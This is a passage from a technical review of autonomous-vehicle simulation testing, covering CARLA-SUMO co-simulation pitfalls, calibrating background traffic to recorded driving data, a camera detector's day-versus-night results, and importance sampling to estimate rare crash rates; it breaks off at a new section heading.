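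Suppose a 4.6-metre car is heading east in SUMO with its front bumper at (100, 50). Its angle is 90°, so the sine is 1 and the cosine is 0. If the offset is zero, the car's centre in CARLA is at x = 100 − 2.3 = 97.7 and y = −50, and its angle is 0°. If the same car heads north, the 2.3-metre correction applies to y instead, so the centre is at (100, −47.7) and the angle is −90°.

The offset is often not zero. The script reads it from SUMO's network file, but people who write their own code have to include it themselves. In the forum post *trouble with implementing sumo carla co simulation*, a user's code for Town04 adds 503.02 to x and 423.76 to y when converting from CARLA to SUMO. With this offset, the eastbound car's centre is at (−405.32, 373.76) in CARLA.

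A large error in the offset is easy to notice. Jakob (2019), in *NetConvert Issue*, helped a user after netconvert had shifted their network by 9,857 metres along one axis and 2,961 along the other. SUMO reported that it could find no road for the vehicle. Shifting the network back fixed the problem, and the option offset.disable-normalization prevents the shift.

An offset error of 3 metres can do more damage because it may not cause an error message. SUMO's cars then appear one lane over in CARLA, or SUMO treats the ego vehicle as if it were in the neighbouring lane. Forgetting to convert positions from the bumper to the centre is similarly hard to spot. It would put every SUMO car in the example 2.3 metres too far forward, so the gap between the ego vehicle and the car in front would be larger than it should be.

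Thomas and colleagues found another cause of misplaced maps. When they added elevation data to their map in RoadRunner, the program adopted the new data's coordinate system and moved the map's origin. This caused problems with physics and navigation in the other programs until the team fixed the origin at a known latitude and longitude.

### Pairing the vehicle types

SUMO needs only a few numbers to describe a car, but CARLA needs a complete 3D model. The file vtypes.json links CARLA's models to SUMO's vehicle types. The script create_sumo_vtypes.py uses this file and a running CARLA server to generate SUMO types with matching dimensions. If the tester skips this step, CARLA picks a random model from the same broad class of vehicle.

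The lengths can then differ. Suppose SUMO simulates a car with its default length of 5 metres and CARLA shows it as a small car 3.8 metres long. The centres coincide, so the front and rear are each 0.6 metres closer to the centre in CARLA than in SUMO. If two such cars are 2.5 metres apart in a queue in SUMO, the gap in CARLA is 3.7 metres.

The ego vehicle also needs a matching type, because SUMO uses the length of its own copy of the vehicle to calculate how far the driver behind is from the ego vehicle's rear bumper.

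### Traffic lights and brake lights

CARLA's *SUMO co-simulation* lists three options for traffic lights. Either CARLA or SUMO can control them, with the other simulator following. The third option, which is the default, is no synchronisation, so each vehicle obeys only the lights in the simulator that created it.

With the default setting, the ego vehicle's camera may show a green light while SUMO has given green to the crossing street. The ego vehicle could then hit crossing traffic even though both obeyed their own signals. A tester could easily blame the planner for such a crash, so the first thing to check after a collision at traffic lights is whether the signals matched in the two simulators.

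If the test is about traffic flow, it usually makes sense to let SUMO control the lights, because its signal plans are more detailed. But SUMO can give individual lanes separate signals, such as a green arrow for the left-turn lane, which CARLA cannot do. The conversion script has an option, guess-tls, that removes these separate signals so that the lights in the two simulators can match.

The traffic lights also need to be in the OpenDRIVE file. When the CARLA team introduced the feature in 2020, it did not work on their existing maps, because they had placed the lights on those maps by hand. RealSim, another link between the two simulators, instead extracts a table of lights from the SUMO network, and a script places them on the CARLA map.

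Vehicle lights are also off by default. Unless the tester sets the sync-vehicle-lights option, SUMO's cars brake and turn in CARLA without brake lights or indicators, just as the Traffic Manager's cars do.

### Cars without physics

The script moves SUMO's cars through CARLA by setting their positions rather than by operating their pedals or steering. This is necessary for the cars to follow SUMO's rules exactly, because a car with its physics switched on might skid or steer slightly wide and end up somewhere else. According to CARLA's changelog, the simulator now discards a vehicle's physics state when a user switches its physics off, which saves computing time.

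As a result, a SUMO car in CARLA does not dip at the front when it brakes, and it can go from steady driving to full braking from one frame to the next. On a wet road, the ego vehicle may slide while the SUMO cars around it stop as if the road were dry. Testers who simulate rain can make the traffic more plausible by lowering the deceleration of SUMO's vehicle types.

Collisions are the least realistic part. If the ego vehicle hits a SUMO car, the impact can throw the ego vehicle aside, but the script moves the other car to its next SUMO position regardless of the impact. It is best to end the run at first contact, because the time of contact and the speeds at that moment are still useful, but the severity of the crash and everything that follows are not.

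A car that is visibly moving may have a velocity of zero in the radar data, because CARLA's physics engine normally supplies a vehicle's velocity and the script changes only its position. Testers therefore need to check the radar's values, for example against the speeds in SUMO, before relying on them.

SUMO's cars also move in jumps. Between exchanges, a car advances 0.75 metres at 15 metres per second and 1.5 metres at 30 metres per second. CARLA computes the ego vehicle's motion in substeps of 0.01 seconds, during which SUMO's cars stand still, so the moment of a collision is uncertain by up to one step. A camera that takes one picture per step will not show the jumps. RealSim updates traffic every 0.1 seconds by default, so its jumps are twice as long.

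A shorter step reduces the jumps but requires more exchanges, and it makes SUMO's drivers react faster. Even at the link's default step, traffic tuned at one-second steps may behave differently unless the tester sets a longer action step length.

### Sideways jumps

SUMO's default lane-change model, LC2013, moves a car into the next lane instantly, which produces a much larger jump. With a lane 3.2 metres wide and a step of 0.05 seconds, the jump is equivalent to moving sideways at 64 metres per second. Tracking software might lose the car and treat it as a new object.

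*Historical Prediction Attention Mechanism based Trajectory Forecasting for Proactive Work Zone Safety* (2025) found LC2013 inadequate for cars merging before a closed lane and used the gradual SL2015 model instead. With SL2015's default settings, the same lane change takes at least 64 steps, and the car moves 5 centimetres in each.

When the official script starts SUMO, it turns on the gradual model by dividing lanes into strips 25 centimetres wide. Jumps are therefore most likely in custom links, or when the script connects to a SUMO process started without this setting.

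If the details of one car's movement are critical, CARLA can simulate that car instead. For the motorway cut-in, a scenario script could steer the car that pulls out, using CARLA's full physics, while SUMO controls the rest of the traffic. RealSim also lets a CARLA client take over a vehicle that already exists in SUMO.

### Right of way and pedestrians

SUMO's drivers react to the position and speed of the ego vehicle's copy, but at a junction they also need its route. The official script gives the copy only a placeholder route. When moveToXY puts the copy on an edge outside this route, SUMO replaces the route with that single edge, which ends at the junction.

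SUMO then has no path for the ego vehicle across the junction, and a driver in a side street may pull out in front of it even though the ego vehicle has priority. If the ego vehicle brakes hard or crashes as a result, this is not good evidence against its software. CARLA's Traffic Manager has a similar weakness at roundabouts, so testers need to check who had right of way with either kind of background traffic.

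When the ego vehicle's destination is known, the tester can give its copy the full route through TraCI. Another setting of moveToXY then keeps this route as long as the vehicle stays within 100 metres of it. If the driving software chooses its own way, the tester has to update the route before each turn, because TraCI can change it only while the vehicle is outside a junction.

The script copies vehicles between the two simulators, but not pedestrians. If a pedestrian in CARLA steps onto the road, the ego vehicle's sensors can detect them, but a SUMO car will drive straight through the same spot. Pedestrians in SUMO don't appear in CARLA either, so a SUMO car may stop at a crossing for someone the ego vehicle's camera cannot detect. TraCI has commands for reading and moving pedestrians, so a tester can extend the script to include them. Otherwise, it is safer to keep pedestrians out of places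 where SUMO's cars drive.

### How fast the link runs

With a step of 0.05 seconds, SUMO, TraCI, the script and CARLA must share 50 milliseconds of computing time per cycle to keep up with real time. CARLA's guide to the link doesn't include running speeds for different numbers of vehicles, but measurements exist for some of the parts.

SUMO's developers timed TraCI on a simulation of Bologna with 9,000 vehicles and 5,000 steps:

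| Method | Python client | C++ client |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO without TraCI | 8 s | 8 s |
| Reading each position separately | 90 s | 80 s |
| Reading positions by subscription | 42 s | 28 s |

With a subscription, the client requests the values once and then receives them after every step. In Python, this raised the rate from 25,000 to 50,000 vehicle positions per second. At 20 steps per simulated second, the higher rate would be enough for 2,500 vehicles in real time if the computer were running nothing else.

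The official script uses subscriptions, so in an ordinary test with a few hundred vehicles, reading the positions should take only a small part of the 50 milliseconds. Libsumo runs SUMO inside the client program, which avoids the network connection and is generally faster still, although subscriptions may not help there.

CARLA is more likely than SUMO to be the bottleneck. The CARLA team reported at the release of version 0.9.8 that every town could run with a hundred vehicles at night at 20 frames per second or more. That is just fast enough for real time at the link's default step, but the figure is for CARLA alone, on 2020 hardware. CARLA doesn't have to calculate the physics of SUMO's cars, but it still has to draw them, and the script sends a separate command for each one.

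It is therefore a good idea to copy only the cars that the ego vehicle could detect. *OpenCAMS* (Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement, in which SUMO runs the traffic of the whole network and CARLA shows only some of the vehicles. TraCI can directly supply the vehicles around a given vehicle, and RealSim's sample settings use a radius of 50 metres. For a motorway test, the radius should be larger than the range of the longest-range sensor, or cars will suddenly appear in the sensor data.

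The official script does not run faster than real time, even on a powerful computer, because it pauses whenever a cycle takes less than 0.05 seconds. The pause makes a run easier to watch on screen, but a tester who needs thousands of runs can remove it from the code.

### The link in Unreal Engine 5

The newer version of CARLA, which runs on Unreal Engine 5, is a risky choice for tests with SUMO because it was released with the link disabled or untested. CARLA's *3rd Party Integrations* still covers the link, but it belongs to the documentation for the older version. The two versions also have separate code, and CARLA's installation instructions direct users of Unreal Engine 5.5 to a branch called ue5-dev.

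There is probably no fundamental obstacle to using the SUMO link with the Unreal Engine 5 version of CARLA. The link needs to create vehicles, set their positions and advance the simulation one step at a time. *A Corridor-Scale CARLA-VISSIM Co-Simulation Framework*, a project from 2026, does all this in that version with VISSIM instead of SUMO. But a tester would have to try the SUMO script and perhaps repair it. Thomas and colleagues used the older version of CARLA for their tests with SUMO.

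### The Vissim link

PTV Vissim is a commercial traffic simulator that also moves vehicles individually. CARLA has had an official link to it since version 0.9.9. CARLA's *PTV-Vissim co-simulation* describes a similar script, with the same default step, but the link does less than the one to SUMO:

| | SUMO link | Vissim link |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic simulator | Free and open-source | Paid licence and an add-on |
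| Traffic lights | Either simulator can control them | Not synchronised |
| Pedestrians | Not copied | Not copied |
| Vehicles created in CARLA | Copied as they appear | Number fixed before the start, 1 by default |
| Example maps | Town01, Town04, Town05 | Town01, Town03 |

Vehicle types are also cruder. In the examples, a motorcycle from CARLA becomes a car in Vissim, so drivers there leave it as much space as a car needs. Vissim also crashes if the tester forgets to choose the vehicle and pedestrian types beforehand.

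*A Corridor-Scale CARLA-VISSIM Co-Simulation Framework for Multi-Intersection Urban Traffic* (2026) fills the main gaps with its own link, which synchronises vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights along a street with several junctions, around an ego vehicle that CARLA controls. In five-minute runs with about 100 vehicles and 100 pedestrians, synchronisation took less than 25 milliseconds per step on average. With steps of 0.05 seconds, this is up to half of the time available for running in real time, and CARLA needs further time to render camera images.

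## 2021 to 2022: traffic fitted to recorded driving, and the first test frameworks

The 2020 link made it easy to surround an ego vehicle in CARLA with SUMO's traffic, but Kusari and colleagues at the University of Michigan doubted that this traffic tested the vehicle well. They objected that SUMO's background vehicles behave in a predetermined way, while real drivers vary. Li, Kusari and LeBlanc (2021), in *A Novel Traffic Simulation Framework for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, described the cars in simulators such as CARLA as "preemptively cautious" in most cases. If all the other drivers keep large gaps and brake early, an ego vehicle that merges too late or follows too closely may never end up in a dangerous situation.

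The university had large collections of naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary people driving on public roads without instructions on how to drive. Its researchers began to use these recordings to build background traffic.

### Drivers sampled from recorded frequencies

Testers estimate a crash rate by dividing the number of simulated drives that end in a crash by the total number of simulated drives. In the earliest of these studies, *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (January 2021), Yan, Feng and colleagues point out that this estimate is correct only if simulated drivers brake, accelerate and change lanes as often as real drivers do in the same situations. Traffic engineers designed the usual car-following models to reproduce traffic jams and flows, which the models can do without matching these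 frequencies. If real drivers occasionally brake hard for no visible reason and simulated drivers never do, the simulation will miss every crash that starts this way, however many drives the testers run.

Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the driver model with tables of recorded frequencies. Their data came from two Michigan programmes. In one, 108 drivers each used an instrumented car for six weeks. The other, Safety Pilot, included 98 cars that recorded their own motion and the vehicles around them. The team kept about 8,200 hours of driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, in daylight and on dry roads.

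They sorted every moment into one of six situations: driving freely, following another car, and four kinds of opportunity to change lanes. When the driver is following another car, the state consists of the driver's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars. The driver has 33 possible actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, and 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared.

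Suppose the recordings contain 2,000 moments in which a car travelled at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind another car at the same speed. If the driver held this speed in 900 of them and braked gently in 240, a simulated driver in the same state has a 45% chance of holding the speed and a 12% chance of braking gently. The simulator draws a new action for every car ten times a second. For states the recordings do not cover, it uses the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule called MOBIL.

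Small errors in these tables add up, because each action leads to the state from which the simulator draws the next one. After some minutes, the cars' speeds no longer matched the recorded ones. To correct this, Yan and colleagues treated a car's speed as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. If P contains the probabilities of moving from each speed to each other speed, the long-run share of time at each speed, π, satisfies

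πᵀP = πᵀ

The team looked for the smallest change to the tables that would make π equal to the recorded distribution of speeds. Suppose there are only two speeds, and at each step a slow car has a 10% chance of speeding up and a fast car has a 20% chance of slowing down. Cars then spend two thirds of their time at the slow speed. If the recorded cars split their time evenly between the two speeds, the smallest correction sets both probabilities to 15%. The team corrected the tables for free driving and car-following this way, but not those for lane changes.

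### How far SUMO was from the recordings

For comparison, Yan and colleagues ran SUMO with two car-following models, the Intelligent Driver Model and Wiedemann 99, after fitting both to the Safety Pilot data. Lane changes followed SUMO's default model, LC2013. The team simulated each kind of traffic on a three-lane motorway in 100 runs of 15 minutes, collecting data in the last five minutes after a ten-minute warm-up.

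They measured the mismatch between simulated and recorded traffic by the Hellinger distance,

H = √(1 − Σ √(p_i · q_i))

where p_i and q_i are the shares of recorded and simulated cars in band i, for example a band of speeds. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If real drivers were spread evenly over five speed bands and all the simulated drivers were in one of them, the distance would be 0.74.

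| Background traffic | Speed | Distance to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO, Intelligent Driver Model | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| SUMO, Wiedemann 99 | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| Recorded frequencies, uncorrected | 0.786 | 0.237 |
| Recorded frequencies, corrected | 0.147 | 0.197 |

Speeds and distances in SUMO fell within narrow ranges, while real ones varied widely. This was also true when the team used parameter values that other researchers had fitted to drivers in Virginia and Shanghai. The corrected tables came much closer to the recordings, although the close match in speed is partly due to the correction having targeted speed.

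Identical driver parameters also explain SUMO's poor result. Yan and colleagues list a single set of fitted values for the Intelligent Driver Model, and traffic flowed at 1,360 cars per hour in each lane. At that flow, the model's equation predicts that identical cars with these values would all settle at about 36 metres per second, some 90 metres apart. The comparison is therefore good evidence against giving every driver the same parameters, but weaker evidence against the equation itself.

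The team then tested a simple ego vehicle, which also used the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, in five million drives of 400 metres in each kind of traffic. It had no crashes among SUMO's cars and 276 among the cars that drew their actions from the corrected tables, or roughly one every 4,500 miles. The new traffic can therefore expose a weak driver, but these results don't show how often the same vehicle would crash on a real road, because Yan and colleagues compared speeds, distances and lane changes with real driving, not crash rates. Crashes also tend to start at very short distances, where recordings are scarce and the simulator often has to use its rules instead.

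Drawing a new action every tenth of a second is also unrealistic because real drivers who brake harder than expected usually keep doing so for a while, whereas independent draws largely cancel out. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, measured this persistence in recordings from German motorways. A driver's deviations from the model stayed clearly correlated for about 1.5 seconds, and the correlation took about 5 seconds to disappear.

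### SUMO-Gym: fitting a range of drivers

Kusari and colleagues kept the Intelligent Driver Model but gave each car its own parameters. They called the result SUMO-Gym, after OpenAI's Gym, a Python library that lets users run many simulations with the same few commands.

A Bayesian fit assigns a probability to every possible set of parameters, whereas an ordinary fit looks for the one set that best reproduces a recording. It starts from a prior, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and raises the probability of sets that predict the recorded behaviour well. With six parameters, the resulting distribution is too complicated to write as a formula, so Kusari and colleagues sampled from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm.

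The algorithm starts with some set of values, such as a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a desired speed of 30 metres per second. It adds a small random amount to each value to get a proposed set, and calculates how probable both sets are given the recorded accelerations. Because the random steps are equally likely in both directions, the probability of accepting the proposal is

α = min(1, Π(proposed) / Π(current))

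where Π is the probability of a set. The algorithm always accepts a better set and accepts one that is half as probable in half of the cases. Otherwise it keeps the current set, and in either case it makes a new proposal. After many thousands of steps, the values it has visited most often are the most probable ones, and their spread shows how uncertain each parameter is.

Kusari and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from 50 cars that all used the same known values. After 100,000 steps, the averages were close to those values. This confirms that the algorithm works when drivers follow the model exactly, but real drivers follow it only approximately.

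They then used recordings from fifty of the Safety Pilot cars. They removed lane changes, all stop-and-go driving and, in the city, the stretches near junctions. On motorways, the desired speed had a single peak at about 30 metres per second. In the city it had two, at 18 and 20. The table compares the average motorway values with those from an earlier study by Schakel and colleagues:

| Parameter | SUMO-Gym | Earlier study |
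|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 29.7 m/s | 34.4 m/s |
| Time gap | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Standstill gap | 63.9 m | 7.0 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.2 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration | 2.0 m/s² | 1.67 m/s² |
| Exponent | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A script draws each background vehicle's parameters from histograms of the fitted values. If 30% of the time-gap values lie between 1.8 and 2.0 seconds, the script has a 30% chance of picking that bin, and every number within the bin is then equally likely. Another script gives the cars random routes through the network, which can be the motorways around Ann Arbor or the centre of Orlando.

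This addresses the complaint about uniform traffic, and later work supports the idea. *sumoITScontrol* (2026) warns that motorway traffic in SUMO is often too stable when all drivers have the same settings, and recommends at least five groups of drivers for each vehicle type. In a driving-simulator study, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers' time gaps ranged from 1.0 seconds at the 10th percentile to 2.4 seconds at the 90th.

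That study also found that a driver's preferred time gap varied more from one occasion to the next than between drivers, but a car in SUMO-Gym keeps the values it receives at the start. The script also appears, from its description, to draw each parameter from the histograms separately. Zhang and Sun found strong correlations between the parameters. For example, drivers with a large standstill gap tended to have a short time gap. Separate draws ignore these correlations and can produce combinations that are rare among real drivers.

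### Could the data reveal the standstill gap?

The standstill gap is SUMO's minGap, the space between cars in a queue, and 63.9 metres is plainly wrong. A queue of twenty cars, each 5 metres long, would stretch for almost 1.4 kilometres. With a gap of 7.0 metres it would take up 240 metres. (Kusari and colleagues also give a motorway range of 65 to 75 metres, which does not even contain their average.)

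The parameter affects moving traffic too, because the Intelligent Driver Model adds it to the desired gap at every speed. If a car follows another at a constant speed v, the model's equation gives a gap of

g = (s_0 + v·T) / √(1 − (v / v_0)⁴)

where s_0 is the standstill gap, T the time gap and v_0 the desired speed. At 25 metres per second, the average SUMO-Gym values produce a gap of 161 metres, compared with 44 metres for the values from the earlier study. A lane would carry about 540 cars an hour instead of 1,850. The fit was meant to replace overcautious traffic, but drivers with these average values would be far more cautious than SUMO's default drivers.

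The main reason is probably the filtering. The formula's numerator, s_0 + v·T, is a straight line when plotted against speed. Its slope is T, and its value at zero speed is s_0, the standstill gap. Without stop-and-go driving, all the data lie far from zero speed, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in s_0. If the distance to the car ahead hardly changes with speed in the recordings, the fit will attribute most of that distance to s_0.

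Treiber and Kesting (2014) had described this problem in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*. Each model parameter applies to certain driving situations, and the standstill gap applies to creeping and stationary traffic. If a situation is missing from the data, they write, the corresponding parameters "must not be calibrated", and researchers should set them to plausible values instead. In their example of the reverse case, a car drove only in congested city traffic, and the fit produced a desired speed of about 1,000 km/h. Similarly, *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) measured the standstill gap only from moments when the following car was moving slower than 1 metre per second.

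In principle, even data without standing traffic could be enough. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, proved that a perfect recording of the gap determines all the parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model in almost every case. But when they searched for very different parameters that would produce nearly the same drive, they found two sets with standstill gaps of 10.6 and 8.4 metres, even with practically no measurement error. A difference of 0.12 seconds in the time gap made up for most of the difference in standstill gap. With realistic errors, the sets could differ much more, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the parameters were no longer identifiable.

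The two Michigan fits show how large the uncertainty can be. Yan and colleagues also fitted the model to Safety Pilot data, from driving at 20 metres per second or more:

| Source of the values | Standstill gap | Time gap | Steady gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 0.1 m | 0.8 s | 24 m |
| Earlier study | 7.0 m | 1.2 s | 44 m |
| Kusari and colleagues | 63.9 m | 2.0 s | 161 m |

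The two teams selected different parts of the data and used different methods, and Yan and colleagues used an exponent of 3 instead of 4. Even so, neither 0.1 nor 63.9 metres is a believable distance between cars in a queue, so neither fit seems to have measured that distance.

Missing slow traffic does not explain everything. With the standstill gap set to 7 metres and the desired gap at a speed of 25 metres per second unchanged, the time gap has to rise from 2.0 to 4.3 seconds, which is also implausible for drivers following another car closely. The recordings may include many moments when the car ahead was so far away that the driver paid little attention to it. Kusari and colleagues also fitted the model by comparing accelerations, which may have contributed. Treiber and Kesting got more reliable results when they simulated the whole drive and compared the gaps.

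In a Bayesian fit, a narrow prior around a few metres would have kept the standstill gap plausible. Zhang and Sun had the opposite kind of data, stop-and-go driving on German motorways. Most of their estimates of the standstill gap were around 3 to 4 metres, but the average desired speed ranged from 12 to 30 metres per second, depending on the version of the model. With a weak prior, they could not determine the desired speed at all, and with a strong one it stayed close to the value they had chosen. A prior can therefore keep a parameter plausible when the data lack the relevant driving situation, but the value is then assumed rather than measured.

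Fitting SUMO to recorded driving is still an open problem. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) provides a benchmark for it, with recordings from the I-24 motorway. Each calibration method may use its own step length and reaction time.

### CARLA-SUMO-Gym

SUMO-Gym produced no sensor data, so Li and colleagues added CARLA to let testers examine perception as well. SAE International, a society of engineers, published their paper in March 2022.

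The tester chooses a motorway or city network. The framework creates routes, draws parameters for the background vehicles from the fitted distributions, and passes both to SUMO, which runs the traffic. CARLA displays the same scene and computes the sensor data. In every step, the driving software receives two kinds of output:

- camera images, lidar points and radar readings from CARLA
- the positions and speeds of neighbouring vehicles, measured along and across the road

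It returns a forward and a sideways acceleration for the ego vehicle, and the simulation advances.

With both outputs, developers can test perception and planning separately, and after changing one module they need to retest only that one. The acceleration commands limit tests of control, because a real car needs pedal and steering commands.

### A car detector by day and by night

Li and colleagues demonstrated the framework with Mask R-CNN, a neural network that finds objects in images and draws a box around each. They used a version from Facebook's Detectron2 software that was trained on COCO, a collection of 330,000 images with 80 kinds of objects, and did not train it further. A camera at the front of the ego vehicle took 800 by 600 pixel images in two scenes, on a bright morning and at night. The team ran three experiments in each scene, each with 200 vehicles and a randomly chosen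 ego vehicle.

CARLA supplied the correct box for each car. To decide whether the detector's box matched it, the team calculated the overlap (intersection over union), which is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. This counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5 but as an error at 0.7.

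Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cars it finds. Suppose an image has ten cars and the detector draws five boxes, four of which match a car. Its precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and its recall is 4/10, or 0.4.

| Overlap threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, morning | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Precision, night | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
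| Recall, morning | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Recall, night | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector found 41% of cars in the morning and 23% at night. Its boxes were about equally reliable in both scenes, so darkness mainly made it miss cars. Missed cars are the more dangerous error for an ego vehicle, because a planner cannot brake for a car that is missing from its input. Li and colleagues conclude that a camera alone may not be enough and suggest combining several sensors, but they did not test lidar or radar.

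The difference between day and night is more informative than the absolute values. The detector had learned from photographs, so it may have done worse on CARLA's images in any light. The paper does not mention excluding cars that were hidden behind others or very far away. If the team counted these, recall would be lower, because even an excellent detector would miss many of them. It also does not mention switching on the lights of SUMO's cars, and unlit cars would be harder to detect at night than real ones.

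The experiment does not show whether the fitted traffic is realistic or makes a better test, because Li and colleagues changed only the lighting. They did not repeat the runs with SUMO's default drivers or compare the traffic with recordings. The detector also did not influence how the ego vehicle drove, so the other drivers' reactions could not affect the detector's score. At most, the fitted parameters affected the score by changing how far away the other cars were, and therefore how large they appeared in the image.

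The team could have tested the claim by running the same planner in default and fitted traffic and counting how often it had to brake hard or came close to a collision. They could then have used recordings from drives left out of the fit to check which of the two was closer to real traffic.

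## 2021 to 2025: making rare dangerous encounters frequent enough to measure

The more closely simulated drivers resemble real ones, the fewer crashes a tester sees. Suppose the ego vehicle crashes on one trip in a million. After n trips, the standard error of the estimated crash rate, as a share of the rate p itself, is about

1 / √(n·p)

Reducing the error to 20% therefore requires about 25 crashes, or 25 million trips. If each trip lasts ten minutes and the simulator runs in real time, that is 475 years of computing. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) describes the same difficulty and gives the chance of a crash in a single time step as between one in a billion and one in a million.

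SUMO's default drivers make the problem worse, because their rules prevent almost all crashes. Scripted scenarios can produce as many crashes as the tester wants, but the number of crashes can't be used to estimate how often the vehicle would crash on a road.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and then corrects for having done so. The simulator draws the background drivers' manoeuvres from altered probabilities, and each trip gets a weight:

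weight = natural probability of the trip / probability of the trip in the altered simulation

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all trips that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of trips.

Suppose the alterations raise the crash rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, and every crash has the same weight, 1/10,000. In 2,500 trips the tester can expect 25 crashes. Their weights add up to 0.0025, and dividing that by the 2,500 trips gives the natural rate of one in a million. The error is again about 20%, because the number of crashes is the same, but the tester has simulated 2,500 trips instead of 25 million.

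Researchers first used this method for single manoeuvres. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) needed 364 simulations to estimate how often another car's lane change leads to a conflict, compared with 5,900 under natural probabilities.

### Why the weights differ

In practice, crashes have different weights. Suppose half of all natural crashes follow a cut-in and half follow a sudden stop by the car ahead, and the alterations make cut-ins far more common but affect sudden stops much less. One trip in a hundred still ends in a crash, but 99% of these crashes follow a cut-in. A cut-in crash then has a weight of about 0.00005, and a sudden-stop crash has a weight of about 0.005, roughly a hundred times as much.

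There is a 78% chance that 2,500 trips include no sudden-stop crash. The estimate is then about 0.5 in a million, half the true rate. A single sudden-stop crash would raise it to about 2.5 in a million. The average over many runs of 2,500 trips is correct, but the tester now needs about 63,000 trips for an error of 20%.

A run without the heavily weighted crashes also looks sound. It contains about 25 crashes of equal weight, so the usual formula gives an estimated error of 20% even though the estimate is off by half. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) warns that rare failures can lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

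Causing more crashes is therefore not enough. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) includes, for comparison, a crude method in which a car's perception detects an obstacle half of the time, whatever the situation. This is likely to cause many crashes, but through sequences of errors that may hardly ever occur naturally. Such crashes have tiny weights, so they add almost nothing to the estimate.

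### One car at a critical moment

The weight of a whole trip is the product of the ratios for all its altered manoeuvres. If a simulator altered every car in every step, the weights would vary too much for the estimate to be useful. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by altering at most one car at a time, and only when it could endanger the ego vehicle. They reasoned that most crashes involve few vehicles and take little time. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic came from crashes with one or two vehicles.

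Their natural traffic came from the Michigan recordings and used tables of recorded manoeuvres, as in the study by Yan and colleagues, but drivers chose a new manoeuvre once per second. In every step, the simulator calculates the criticality of each manoeuvre open to each nearby car:

criticality = natural probability of the manoeuvre × probability that it leads to a crash with the ego vehicle

The second factor depends on how the ego vehicle will react. The testers did not know this in advance, so they used a stand-in driver that follows the Intelligent Driver Model and the lane-changing rule MOBIL.

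Suppose a car in the next lane has a natural chance of 1 in 10,000 of cutting in, and a cut-in would cause a crash half of the time. The criticality of the cut-in is the product of these two probabilities, 0.00005. The car ahead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, with a 1% risk of a crash, so the criticality of that manoeuvre is 0.00001. The simulator adds up the criticality of each car's manoeuvres and selects the car with the highest total, here the one in the next lane. The other cars continue to drive naturally.

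The selected car draws its manoeuvre from a mixture:

q = ε · natural probability + (1 − ε) · share of the car's total criticality

With ε (epsilon) at 0.5, the car cuts in about half of the time. The ratio for a cut-in is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The ratio for any other action is 2, because the simulation has halved the probability of everything else. A trip in which the car passes up three chances and cuts in at the fourth has a weight of 2 · 2 · 2 · 0.0002 = 0.0016, eight times that of a trip in which it cuts in at the first.

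In the experiments, the simulator altered about six manoeuvres per mile, or 1.5% to 1.7% of those made by cars near the ego vehicle. Each test covered 400 metres, so it typically contained one or two alterations.

### How much faster it was

Feng and colleagues tested two simple driving programs. One used the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, and the other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The team simulated each until the 90% confidence interval for its crash rate was within 30% of the estimate, which is close to the 20% standard error used above. The rule-based program needed 87,400 tests instead of the 43.9 million needed in natural traffic, about 500 times fewer. The learned program needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. The estimated crash rates agreed with those from natural traffic, as did the learned program's rates for five separate types of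 crash.

The speed-up varied with the program being tested and the value of ε. When the team repeated the tests ten times for each of three values of ε, the learned program needed an average of 2,270 to 9,400 tests, a speed-up of 15,000 to 62,000 times. For the rule-based program, the speed-up was about 240 to 390 times.

Much of this effort was needed because the crashes had unequal weights. The learned program crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests, so well under a thousand tests would have been enough if every crash had had the same weight.

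A poor stand-in driver makes the method slower but in theory does not bias the result, because the mixture keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. However, the ego vehicle may have a flaw that the stand-in lacks and crash after a manoeuvre that the simulator rates as harmless. Such crashes remain about as rare as in natural traffic, and each has a weight near 1, compared with a few millionths for an average crash. A run of 23,200 tests will almost certainly include none of them. The method is therefore weakest at estimating how often a vehicle fails in ways that the stand-in does not.

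The study used the open-source program highway-env, rather than SUMO, to move the cars, and CARLA to supply realistic images of the scene. The results concern only driving decisions, and Feng and colleagues name the lack of perception tests as a limitation.

### Learning when to attack

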